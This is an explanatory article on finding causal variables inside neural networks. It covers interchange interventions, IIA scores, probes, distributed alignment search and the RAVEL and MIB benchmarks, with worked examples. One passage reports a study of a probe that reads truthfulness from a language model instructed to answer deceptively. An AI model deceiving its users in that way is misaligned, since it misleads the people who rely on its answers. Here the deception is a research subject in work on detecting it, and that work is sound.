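# Finding causal variables inside trained networks: case studies and benchmarks

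## What it means to find a causal variable in a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, using weights learned in training. Anyone with access to the network can read every number in that chain, but the numbers are unlabeled. A person looking at them cannot tell whether the network reaches its answers through recognizable steps, such as adding two numbers before adding a third, or checking whether two objects are the same. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe a network's internal workings in terms of such steps.

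Correct outputs do not show how a network computes them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person would probably add x and y, then add z. The network might do the same, or it might add y and z first, or sum all three in a single step. The output is x + y + z in every case, so no number of test questions can distinguish these possibilities, and doing so requires an experiment on the inside of the network.

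The experiment starts with a *high-level causal model*, which is a hypothesized algorithm written as variables and rules for computing each variable from the others. For the sum, the rules are S = x + y and output = S + z. The intermediate quantity S is a *causal variable* because its value depends on the input and affects the output. An *alignment* is the claim that S corresponds to a particular part of the network's internal state, together with a way of translating the numbers there into values of S.

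### Swapping values between inputs

Testing an alignment takes two inputs, a *base input* and a *counterfactual input* that supplies a replacement value. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the counterfactual (4, 5, 6). In the high-level causal model, taking S from the counterfactual and everything else from the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. An *interchange intervention* does the same in the network. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the numbers at the location the alignment assigns to S, then runs it on (1, 2, 3), overwrites the numbers at that location with the recorded ones, and lets the computation continue.

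If the output is 12, the network has behaved as the hypothesis predicts. An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference. An output of 15 would suggest that the place held the sum of all three numbers, which is a different variable.

Interchange interventions are a form of activation patching, which also includes setting internal values to zero or adding noise to them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for interchange interventions, which is that they only set each component to a value it would really have on some input.

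One successful swap could be luck, so experimenters run many and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level causal model, $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $X$ for the causal variable and $\Pi_X$ for the part of the network that the alignment assigns to it. Over a set $D$ of pairs of a base $b$ and a counterfactual $c$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b) \,\big]$$

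The subscript $X \leftarrow c$ means that $X$ takes the value it has on $c$, and likewise for $\Pi_X$. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, so IIA is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If a hypothesis has several variables, each can take its value from a separate counterfactual input. The comparison uses only final outputs, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that it therefore ignores the high-level model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph.

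The theory behind the score is causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal system faithfully summarizes a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares this to the relation between assembly code and the hardware that runs it. Intervening on the detailed system and then translating the result into the simple system's terms must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the simple system. An alignment between the two systems uses three operations: ignoring some low-level variables, treating groups of them as single variables, and merging values whose differences do not matter. These operations allow the summary to be far simpler than the network and still be exact.

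Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. An alignment in a language model therefore usually specifies a layer, a token position, and some part of the vector there.

### Present in the vector, but not used

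An easier way to look for S would be to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the value of S from a hidden vector (the list of numbers at one place inside the network). If the probe succeeds, the vector contains information about S, but the network may not use that information.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network in which a probe can recover a variable that has no effect on the output. The network takes three digits i, j and k and has three hidden units. The first unit holds i + j, the second holds i + j + k, and the third holds k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly. But with base (1, 2, 3) and counterfactual (4, 5, 6), swapping that unit changes its value from 3 to 9 while the output stays at 6. The algorithm, which adds k to i + j, would give 12. Over all possible pairs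 of inputs, the IIA of this alignment is 6.7%, and the only successes are pairs whose inputs already have the same i + j.

That network is a constructed example, but trained networks behave similarly. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version, they kept only training examples in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe recovered tense from one such encoder with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data (guessing gives 50%). Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When they started from random word vectors instead, the two figures dropped to about 63% and 64%, still above chance and nearly equal. In a synthetic task, they inserted an irrelevant letter into the input strings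 at random, and a probe could still detect its presence well above chance.

The same gap appears in more recent work on language models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials the model had answered wrongly, a probe on the final-layer residual stream recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, where chance was about 2%. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads true or false from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the probe's direction down into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite a hidden vector as a few active features out of thousands, and then deleted groups of features. Deleting features that weighed heavily in the probe and also strongly influenced the model's output flipped between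 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. This is one model on one task, and the margin was smaller in repeat runs (10.5% against 5.9%), but the order of the three groups held each time.

A probe shows what information is available at a given place in a network, and a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. But to find out which steps the network takes, the experimenter has to change something and watch the output.

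### The AND network, worked through

An intervention can mislead too, if it swaps the wrong thing. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes logical AND: given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it should answer true only if both are 1. It has two hidden units,

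$$h_1 = x_1 \cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ,$$

and it answers true when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above 0. With cos 20° ≈ 0.94 and sin 20° ≈ 0.34, the four possible inputs give these values:

| Input [x₁, x₂] | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
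| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 | true |

The answers are all correct. The obvious algorithm has two causal variables, V₁ for the truth of the first input and V₂ for the truth of the second, and outputs V₁ AND V₂. The obvious alignment matches V₁ to h₁ and V₂ to h₂.

Now suppose the base is [0, 1], the counterfactual is [1, 1], and we swap the first variable. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes true and V₂ was already true, so the output is true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Since 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 is negative, the network's output is false, and the alignment fails.

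The weights explain this result. Turning x₁ on adds 0.94 to h₁ and 0.34 to h₂. Swapping h₁ alone transfers only the first contribution, and the missing 0.34 is exactly the difference between +0.08 and −0.26. A probe would not have revealed this problem. Across the four inputs, h₁ is above 0.3 whenever x₁ is 1 and below it whenever x₁ is 0, so a threshold reads x₁ off h₁ without error.

The remedy is to rotate the hidden vector back by 20° before swapping anything:

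$$y_1 = h_1 \cos 20^\circ + h_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad y_2 = -h_1 \sin 20^\circ + h_2 \cos 20^\circ.$$

Substituting the definitions of h₁ and h₂ gives y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, so the base has coordinates (0, 1). Taking y₁ from the counterfactual changes them to (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The sum is +0.08, so the network outputs true, as the algorithm predicts. Swapping y₁ always produces the hidden vector of a real input, the one with the counterfactual's x₁ and the base's x₂, so every other pair works as well and IIA is 100%.

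The network was the same in both tests, with V₁ spread over both hidden units. The experimenter missed it in the first test because of the coordinates chosen for the swap. A failed swap is therefore evidence against the alignment tested, but much weaker evidence that the variable is absent.

A *featurizer* is a map, like this rotation, from a hidden vector to other coordinates, together with a way to map back. In this example, the correct angle is visible in the weights. Nobody could guess the correct rotation for BERT, an early transformer language model whose hidden vectors have 768 coordinates. Distributed alignment search, the method introduced in the 2023 paper, learns the rotation by gradient descent. Another option is to change the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the source of the original AND example, starts with a network whose IIA is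 81.25% under the chosen alignment and retrains its weights, and a single update raises the IIA to 100%. The retrained network usefully has the desired structure, but this is no longer a finding about the original network.

### Reading the score

The failed alignment with h₁ still scores surprisingly well. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and counterfactual, counting each input paired with itself, and swapping h₁ fails only on the pair above. The alignment's IIA is therefore 15/16, or about 94%.

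An intervention that did nothing would still score 75%, because on 12 of the 16 pairs the algorithm predicts the output that the base already gives. The output should change on only four pairs, and swapping h₁ gets three of them right. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues addressed this problem by focusing on what they called impactful pairs, those on which the swap should change the output. An IIA score means little unless we know how many of these pairs it includes.

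A score of 100% means that the algorithm abstracts the network under that alignment and on those inputs. It may not do so on other inputs. For example, when the AND network receives [2, 0], an input it was never meant to handle, h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is about +0.76, so the network answers true although the second input is 0. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) states formally that agreement under interchange interventions is constructive abstraction, the exact relation described above, limited to certain input states. With a language model, the conclusion is less certain because experimenters can only try a sample of the possible pairs.

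A perfect score also doesn't single out one algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis had only one intermediate variable, the finished answer, and aligned it with the whole hidden vector. Swapping the whole vector always gives the counterfactual's answer, as this hypothesis predicts, so this hypothesis also scores 100%. Both descriptions of the network are true, but the one with V₁ and V₂ is more informative because it separates two quantities that the other combines.

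Geiger and colleagues interpret a score below 100% in their 2023 paper as the degree to which the abstraction holds on average. Two alignments with the same IIA can therefore fail on quite different inputs. In 2021 they had used a different measure, the largest subset of inputs within which every swap succeeds in both directions. For the alignment with h₁, the only two inputs that cannot both belong to such a subset are [0, 1] and [1, 1], so the algorithm describes the network exactly on three of the four inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) returns to this idea and searches for the regions of the input space on which an abstraction holds completely.

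## The methods being compared

The right coordinates for a swap were visible in the AND network's weights, but they aren't in a language model's, so researchers need a procedure for finding them. Several exist, some of them invented for other purposes, and nearly all fit one template.

### A common form

The researcher first chooses a hidden vector, for example the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Call its value $\mathbf{h}_b$ on the base input and $\mathbf{h}_c$ on the counterfactual input. A featurizer $\mathcal{F}$ maps both to new coordinates. A mask $\mathbf{m}$, which is a list of zeros and ones, marks the coordinates that the alignment assigns to the causal variable. The researcher takes the marked coordinates from the counterfactual and the others from the base, then maps the result back:

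$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big((\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{m})\odot\mathcal{F}(\mathbf{h}_b) + \mathbf{m}\odot\mathcal{F}(\mathbf{h}_c)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The rest of the network then runs unchanged on $\mathbf{h}'$. In the successful test on the AND network, $\mathcal{F}$ was the 20° rotation and $\mathbf{m}$ was (1, 0).

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, used this form to compare methods on a benchmark that tests whether a swap can change one attribute of a city, such as its continent, without changing its language. Mueller and colleagues also used it for their 2025 benchmark. Both papers treat the choice of hidden vector as separate from the method. Huang and colleagues tried every method on the last token of the entity's name at each of the 32 layers of Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, and reported the best score. For most of their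 tasks, Mueller and colleagues searched a few hand-picked token positions at each layer. The methods differ in how they obtain $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathbf{m}$.

The simplest method, the *full-vector baseline*, swaps the whole vector without transforming it first. It needs no labels or training, and its map is trivially invertible. It fails when the vector also encodes information that should not change. For example, replacing the whole vector for Paris with the one for Tokyo may lead the model to place Paris in Asia, but it may also lead the model to answer that people in Paris speak Japanese.

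A high baseline score can be misleading, depending on where it is measured. Mueller and colleagues point out that when the variable is the answer itself, a perfect score is logically guaranteed at the last token of the last layer, because the vector there determines the next word.

### Features found without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a collection of vectors varies most. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. If the researcher keeps every component, they form an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so the map is exactly invertible.

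This procedure doesn't use the causal variable, so a separate step has to pick the components. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the components. They used an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights to zero, and kept the components whose weight exceeded a threshold.

PCA's weakness is that it ranks directions by variance, which may not reflect how much a direction matters to the variable. In the AND network, an extreme case, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each have a variance of 0.25 over the four inputs and their covariance is zero, so the hidden vectors spread equally in every direction. Any rotation then gives a valid set of principal components, and PCA doesn't single out 20°. In Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues found that the classifier mostly picked the leading components whatever penalty they set, and that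 most attributes did best with the largest swap they tried, which is closer to the full-vector baseline.

PCA also needs at least as many examples as a vector has coordinates to determine all of the vector's components. Mueller and colleagues suspect that their multiple-choice task has too few, with only about 100 examples.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes in the other direction and expands the vector into many more features than it has coordinates. The encoder and decoder are

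$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b}_2)+\mathbf{b}_1\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_2\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_2,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes

$$\lVert \mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2 + \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1,$$

summed over many hidden vectors. The left-hand term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the L1 term rewards having few active features. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on the hidden vectors from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity, expanding 4,096 coordinates to 16,384 features. They selected features with the same kind of classifier as for PCA.

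The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is never exactly equal to $\mathbf{h}$. Even if a researcher encodes and decodes a vector without exchanging anything, the network receives a slightly different vector and may give a different answer. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger this error is, the less the experiment can reveal about the original network.

Mueller and colleagues deal with this by adding the base input's error, $\mathbf{h}_b-\hat{\mathbf{h}}_b$, back after decoding. If no features are swapped, the result is then exactly $\mathbf{h}_b$. This only partly fixes the problem, because any information about the variable that the autoencoder fails to capture stays in the error and keeps its base value. Researchers still dispute whether SAE features are good candidates for causal variables, which a later section discusses.

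### From probes to subspaces

A linear probe predicts a concept from a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates. The weights pick out a direction, and a researcher can exchange the vector's component along it. One direction is rarely enough for a concept with many values, such as country, so Huang and colleagues used a *relaxed linear adversarial probe* (RLAP), which finds a subspace of $k$ dimensions. It solves

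$$\min_{\theta}\max_{W} \sum \mathrm{CE}\big(\theta^\top(I-W^\top W)\,\mathbf{h},\; A\big),$$

where $A$ is the correct label, such as "France", and the rows of $W$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors. CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it is low when the classifier is confident and right.

Multiplying by $I-W^\top W$ removes the vector's component in the subspace. Training adjusts the classifier $\theta$ to predict the label from what remains, and $W$ to make that prediction as hard as possible. If training succeeds, the subspace defined by $W$ contains everything a linear classifier could use to predict the label. The swap then exchanges the components in this subspace. The featurizer is an orthogonal matrix, so it is exactly invertible.

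RLAP uses a concept label for each vector, but its loss never involves running the language model on an altered vector. Like any probe, it can therefore identify information that the model does not use.

Testing a probe on entities from its training data can also overstate what it has learned. At layer 7 of Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues found linear classifiers that read nearly every attribute almost perfectly when entities from training appeared in new sentences. For unseen entities, accuracy was still 96% for a city's continent but only 1% for a Nobel laureate's year of birth. A classifier that had only learned to recognize each laureate would show the same drop in accuracy.

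### Choosing coordinates by their effect

The remaining methods use the network's behavior as the training signal. Each training example has a base input, a counterfactual input and a *counterfactual output*, which is the answer the high-level causal model gives after the swap. Training adjusts the swap until the network gives that answer.

Binary masking (DBM) applies this idea to the mask. It leaves the hidden vector in its original coordinates and learns which ones to exchange. Gradient descent cannot adjust a list of zeros and ones directly, since it works by small changes, so DBM gives each coordinate an adjustable score $a_i$ and converts it to a weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$:

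$$\mathbf{h}' = \big(\mathbf{1}-\sigma(\mathbf{a}/T)\big)\odot\mathbf{h}_b + \sigma(\mathbf{a}/T)\odot\mathbf{h}_c$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DBM}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}'}(b),\; y\big)+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_{\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}'}(b)$ is the network's output on the base input after the swap, and $y$ is the counterfactual output. The L1 term encourages the mask to be sparse. Huang and colleagues found that $\lambda$ worked best at around 0.001, while Mueller and colleagues trained without this penalty.

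The temperature $T$ starts high and falls during training. A score of 0.05 gives a weight of about 0.51 at $T=1$ and 0.99 at $T=0.01$. Early in training, the swap therefore blends the two vectors, and every coordinate can still move toward either one. By the end, almost every coordinate comes from one input or the other. Mueller and colleagues lower $T$ from 1 to 0.01, and Huang and colleagues lower it from 0.01 to 10⁻⁷.

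DBM uses the original coordinates, so its map is exactly invertible, but it fails when the variable is spread across several coordinates. The AND network has only four possible masks. The best one for $V_1$ exchanges $h_1$ alone and still gets one pair in 16 wrong, so training can't get the error any lower.

A learned mask can also be combined with another featurizer. Mueller and colleagues use one to select principal components and SAE features, whereas *RAVEL* uses a classifier.

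### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the coordinates themselves. It looks for an orthogonal matrix $Q$ that rotates the hidden vector so that the first $k$ new coordinates correspond to the variable. With one variable to align, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}'}(b),\; y\big)$$

over pairs of inputs. Both the network and the high-level causal model stay frozen, and only the rotation changes.

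A full rotation of a 4,096-dimensional vector has 16.8 million entries, but the swap depends only on the $k$ directions that it exchanges. Both benchmarks therefore learn just those, as the perpendicular unit rows of a matrix $W$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_b + W^\top W(\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_b)$$

The method takes the difference between the two hidden vectors, keeps the part that lies in the subspace, and adds it to the base vector. The part of the base vector outside the subspace doesn't change.

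The AND network is small enough to follow one training step by hand. The subspace is a single direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so the only number to learn is $\theta$. Suppose training starts at $\theta=0$, which swaps only $h_1$, and uses the pair that failed before, with base [0, 1] and counterfactual [1, 1]. The variable is $V_1$, and the counterfactual output is true.

1. Run the network on both inputs. The hidden vectors are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28), and they differ by (0.94, 0.34).
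2. Keep the part of the difference that lies along (1, 0), which is (0.94, 0), and add it to the base vector. This gives (0.60, 0.94).
3. Continue the computation. The final sum is −0.26, so the answer is false. If we treat that sum as the log-odds of answering true, the probability of true is 0.43.
4. Compute the loss, −ln 0.43, which is about 0.83.
5. Compute how the loss changes with the angle. Turning the direction slightly toward $h_2$ brings across some of the missing 0.34, and the loss falls at a rate of 0.72 per radian.
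6. Move the angle in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, it goes from 0° to about 4°.

At 4°, the sum is −0.17 and the loss is 0.78. The answer is still false, but the swap is closer to working, and after more steps the sum crosses zero at about 14°. In a language model the step is the same, except that $W$ has many more entries and the gradient passes back through all the later layers.

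This pair alone would push the angle to 32.5°, well past the correct rotation, but other pairs prevent that. With base [1, 1] and counterfactual [1, 0], $V_1$ is true on both inputs, so the answer should stay true, but the swap turns it false beyond about 23°. All 16 pairs come out right between roughly 14° and 23°, so the IIA is 100% throughout that range. Even in this tiny network, a perfect score does not determine the exact direction.

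Gradient descent makes the search feasible. Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying every set of 32 of BERT's 768 original coordinates would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. DAS took 1,105 seconds for one layer. DAS still takes much longer per example than training an SAE. Using the same type of graphics card for both, Huang and colleagues needed about 50 seconds to train DAS on 1,000 pairs with a 128-dimensional subspace, and 100 seconds to train an SAE for one pass through 100,000 examples. Once the hidden vectors are stored, SAE training does not require running the language model.

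Gradient descent in DAS can stop at a poor rotation, so Geiger and colleagues ran each search three times and reported the best result. A rotation also cannot isolate a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. In a very large network, the search covers so many directions that it can turn up some that fit the variable by accident. Geiger and colleagues got above-chance IIA even on an untrained network when its hidden layer was far larger than its input.

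The researcher also has to choose $k$. If it is too small, the swap misses part of the variable, and if it is too large, the swap includes other information. Mueller and colleagues used 16 dimensions for the carried digit in addition problems and half of the residual stream's dimensions for the answer to a multiple-choice question.

### Learning the size of the subspace

To be sure of the best size for a vector with 1,024 coordinates, a researcher would have to run DAS 1,024 times. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. If the variable occupies the rotated coordinates between two boundaries $l$ and $r$, coordinate $i$ gets the weight

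$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-l}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{r-i}{\beta}\right)$$

The weight is near 1 well inside the boundaries and near 0 well outside them. As in DBM, a temperature (here $\beta$) controls how sharp the edges are, and Wu and colleagues lowered it from 50 to 0.1. Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 400. At the initial temperature, coordinate 390 has a weight of about 0.55 and coordinate 410 about 0.45, so moving the boundary changes the loss smoothly. At the final temperature, the two weights are effectively 1 and 0. The final evaluation sets all weights to exactly 0 or 1, which makes the swap an ordinary one.

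The loss is again cross-entropy on counterfactual outputs. In one of the paper's training pairs, the model must say yes if a price lies within a given range. The base input has a range of \$2.50 to \$7.50 and a price of \$1.50, and the counterfactual input has a range of \$3.50 to \$8.50 and a price of \$9.50. The correct answer to both is no. The causal variable is whether the price is above the lower limit, which is false for the base and true for the counterfactual. After the swap, the algorithm treats \$1.50 as above the lower limit, and since it is also below \$7.50, the counterfactual output is yes. The output stays no if nothing is swapped or if the counterfactual's entire answer is copied over. To produce yes, a swap must transfer the lower-limit comparison without the upper-limit one.

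Boundless DAS needs the full rotation matrix because the number of directions to keep is not fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues could handle this matrix for one token at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model. Ten tokens together would need a matrix with 1.6 billion entries, which was too large for their hardware. Like DAS, the method is also limited to linear subspaces.

### Penalizing side effects

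In *RAVEL*, the loss for ordinary DAS covers only swaps that should change the answer. A subspace that moves a city's continent scores well under this loss even if it also moves the language. Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues introduced, adds a term for questions about the other attributes. If the target attribute is $A$ and the set of all attributes is $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MDAS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}}(A)+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(A^*)$$

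$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}}$ is the DAS loss defined above. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}$ is the cross-entropy between the output after the same swap and the base city's value for another attribute. When Tokyo's value replaces Paris's in the continent subspace, "Paris is in the continent of" should continue with "Asia", and "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French".

Multi-task training departs less from the original method than its name suggests. The objective that Geiger and colleagues defined in 2023 uses the high-level causal model to label any pair of inputs, including pairs whose answer should stay the same. A causal model with separate variables for continent and language would already predict "French" when only the continent is changed. Multi-task training explicitly includes such cases and sets their weight.

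The same extra loss term works for binary masking. Huang and colleagues found that multi-task masks generally did better without a sparsity penalty, because swapping an unnecessary coordinate tends to disturb another attribute, which already raises the loss. The extra term cannot separate two attributes that the network never separates. In that case the two parts of the loss conflict, and training ends in a compromise between them.

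### Supervision and fair comparison

The methods differ greatly in how much supervision they receive. In the table, "concept labels" are the correct values of the concept for each input, and "counterfactual outputs" are the answers the network should give after a swap.

| Method | Supervision in building the features | Supervision in selecting them | Exactly invertible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | none | none | yes |
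| PCA as Huang and colleagues use it | none | concept labels | yes, with all components |
| SAE as Huang and colleagues use it | none | concept labels | no |
| RLAP | concept labels | concept labels | yes |
| PCA as Mueller and colleagues use it | none | counterfactual outputs | yes, with all components |
| SAE as Mueller and colleagues use it | none | counterfactual outputs | only with the error added back |
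| DBM | none | counterfactual outputs | yes |
| DAS | counterfactual outputs | none (size set by hand) | yes |
| Boundless DAS | counterfactual outputs | counterfactual outputs | yes |
| Multi-task DAS | counterfactual outputs, including unchanged answers | none (size set by hand) | yes |

Huang and colleagues list PCA and SAEs as having no supervision, but they used attribute labels to select among the features these methods learned without supervision. They also tuned every method's settings on a development set and chose the number of dimensions for RLAP and DAS using the benchmark score. So even the methods with the least supervision benefited a little from intervention results.

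The benchmarks favor DAS because it optimizes almost exactly what they measure, since its loss is a smooth version of IIA. An SAE optimizes reconstruction and sparsity, and a probe optimizes prediction. DAS is therefore likely to score highest, so Mueller and colleagues treat its score as a "skyline", an upper reference point for judging featurizers that learn without supervision.

Testing on new inputs removes part of DAS's advantage over an SAE. The main tables in the 2023 DAS paper report IIA on the training data, whereas *RAVEL* tests on entities or sentence templates held out from training. A held-out test can expose a rotation that fits only its training pairs. DAS still has an advantage, though, because it was trained for this kind of test and the SAE was not.

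If DAS outperforms an SAE, we can therefore conclude that a better subspace exists and that someone who already has the hypothesis can find it. We can't conclude that DAS is the better tool for someone without a hypothesis, because they couldn't write down the counterfactual outputs it needs.

Comparisons are easier to interpret when the methods use the same kind of supervision. DAS and DBM learn from the same counterfactual outputs, so a gap between them mostly reflects the benefit of rotating the vector. Likewise, when Mueller and colleagues train one mask on SAE features and another on the original coordinates, the difference in performance reflects what the autoencoder contributes. In *RAVEL*, however, the SAE differs from DAS in both its features and how they are selected, so we can't tell from its score alone which difference made it perform worse.

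## Small networks trained on hierarchical equality and counting

The designers of the AND network chose its weights, so they knew its structure before they tested it. A harder test uses a network that learns its own weights, on a task simple enough for a person to list the plausible algorithms. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on such a task, called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and must answer true if both pairs contain equal objects or neither does, and false if only one does. For example, the correct answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but false for (A, B, C, C).

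### A task from research on animal minds

The hierarchical equality task comes from psychology. In 1983, David Premack suggested that judging relations between relations might be a kind of abstraction that only language makes possible. In a 1997 study, however, chimpanzees succeeded at a task of this kind, though only if they had first learned to judge single pairs as same or different.

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, found that ordinary networks could learn hierarchical equality from examples, though slowly. They tested the networks only on objects absent from training. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples, and one with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000. The researchers then trained a network on single pairs and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to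 the two results. This network scored above chance without any examples of the full task and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples.

In that last design, the researchers imposed the two intermediate equalities. An ordinary network might compute them too, or it might reach the same answers another way.

### What DAS found, layer by layer

The network in the 2023 experiment represents each object as a list of random numbers. It passes the four lists through three hidden layers, and a weighted sum of the third layer's units determines whether the output is true or false. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network answered every test question correctly.

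Geiger and colleagues compared three high-level causal models, all of which solve the task. The first computes both equalities and then compares them. The second computes only the left equality and does the rest in one step. The third stores the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the final step. Each cell below lists the IIA of the three models in that order (both equalities / left equality only / first object).

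| Hidden units | Coordinates per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 / 0.85 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 / 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 / 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.57 / 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.52 | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
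| 32 | 16 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.49 | 0.67 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| Brute-force search over neurons | | 0.60 / 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.57 / 0.54 |
| Nearest neuron-aligned match | | 0.73 / 0.60 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.49 / 0.48 |

The answers are balanced between true and false, so guessing gives about 0.50. The DAS figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of three seeds on training data, but they are still much higher than those from swapping individual neurons. In layer 1, the two equalities reach 1.00 with a learned rotation, compared with 0.60 for brute-force search and 0.73 for the neuron-aligned match closest to that rotation.

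Individual neurons could do better than either of those baselines. The brute-force search tried only blocks of adjacent neurons, which is presumably why the other baseline, which could pick scattered ones, was able to beat it.

The scores don't distinguish between the first two algorithms. If a network computes both equalities in separate subspaces, swapping the left one alone must also work, so the second algorithm describes the same network in less detail. The left-only score is still lower with 16 units and eight coordinates, at 0.90 against 1.00. But the left-hand subspace from the better alignment would have done well on both tests, so the search probably happened to find a worse rotation in the left-only case.

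The near-chance scores in layer 3 are easy to misread as a discovery about what the network learned, when the design of the network guarantees a poor score there. The output depends on a weighted sum of the third layer's units, so after a swap it is the sum of a contribution from the base and one from the counterfactual. Call the base's contribution $f_1$ if its right pair is equal and $f_0$ if not, and the counterfactual's contribution $g_1$ or $g_0$ according to its left pair. If a positive total means true, the algorithm requires

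$$f_1+g_1>0,\quad f_0+g_0>0,\quad f_1+g_0<0,\quad f_0+g_1<0.$$

Added together, the first two conditions require the sum of all four contributions to be positive, and the last two require it to be negative, so at least one condition must fail. This caps the score at 75% on balanced data. The AND network also had a weighted sum right after the swap, but a weighted sum can compute AND. The drop in layer 2 does depend on what the network learned, because another layer of processing follows the swap.

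Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with ten seeds and scored it on held-out data. Rotations again did much worse in the third layer, but the drop disappeared with a non-linear featurizer.

### Equality, or two stored objects?

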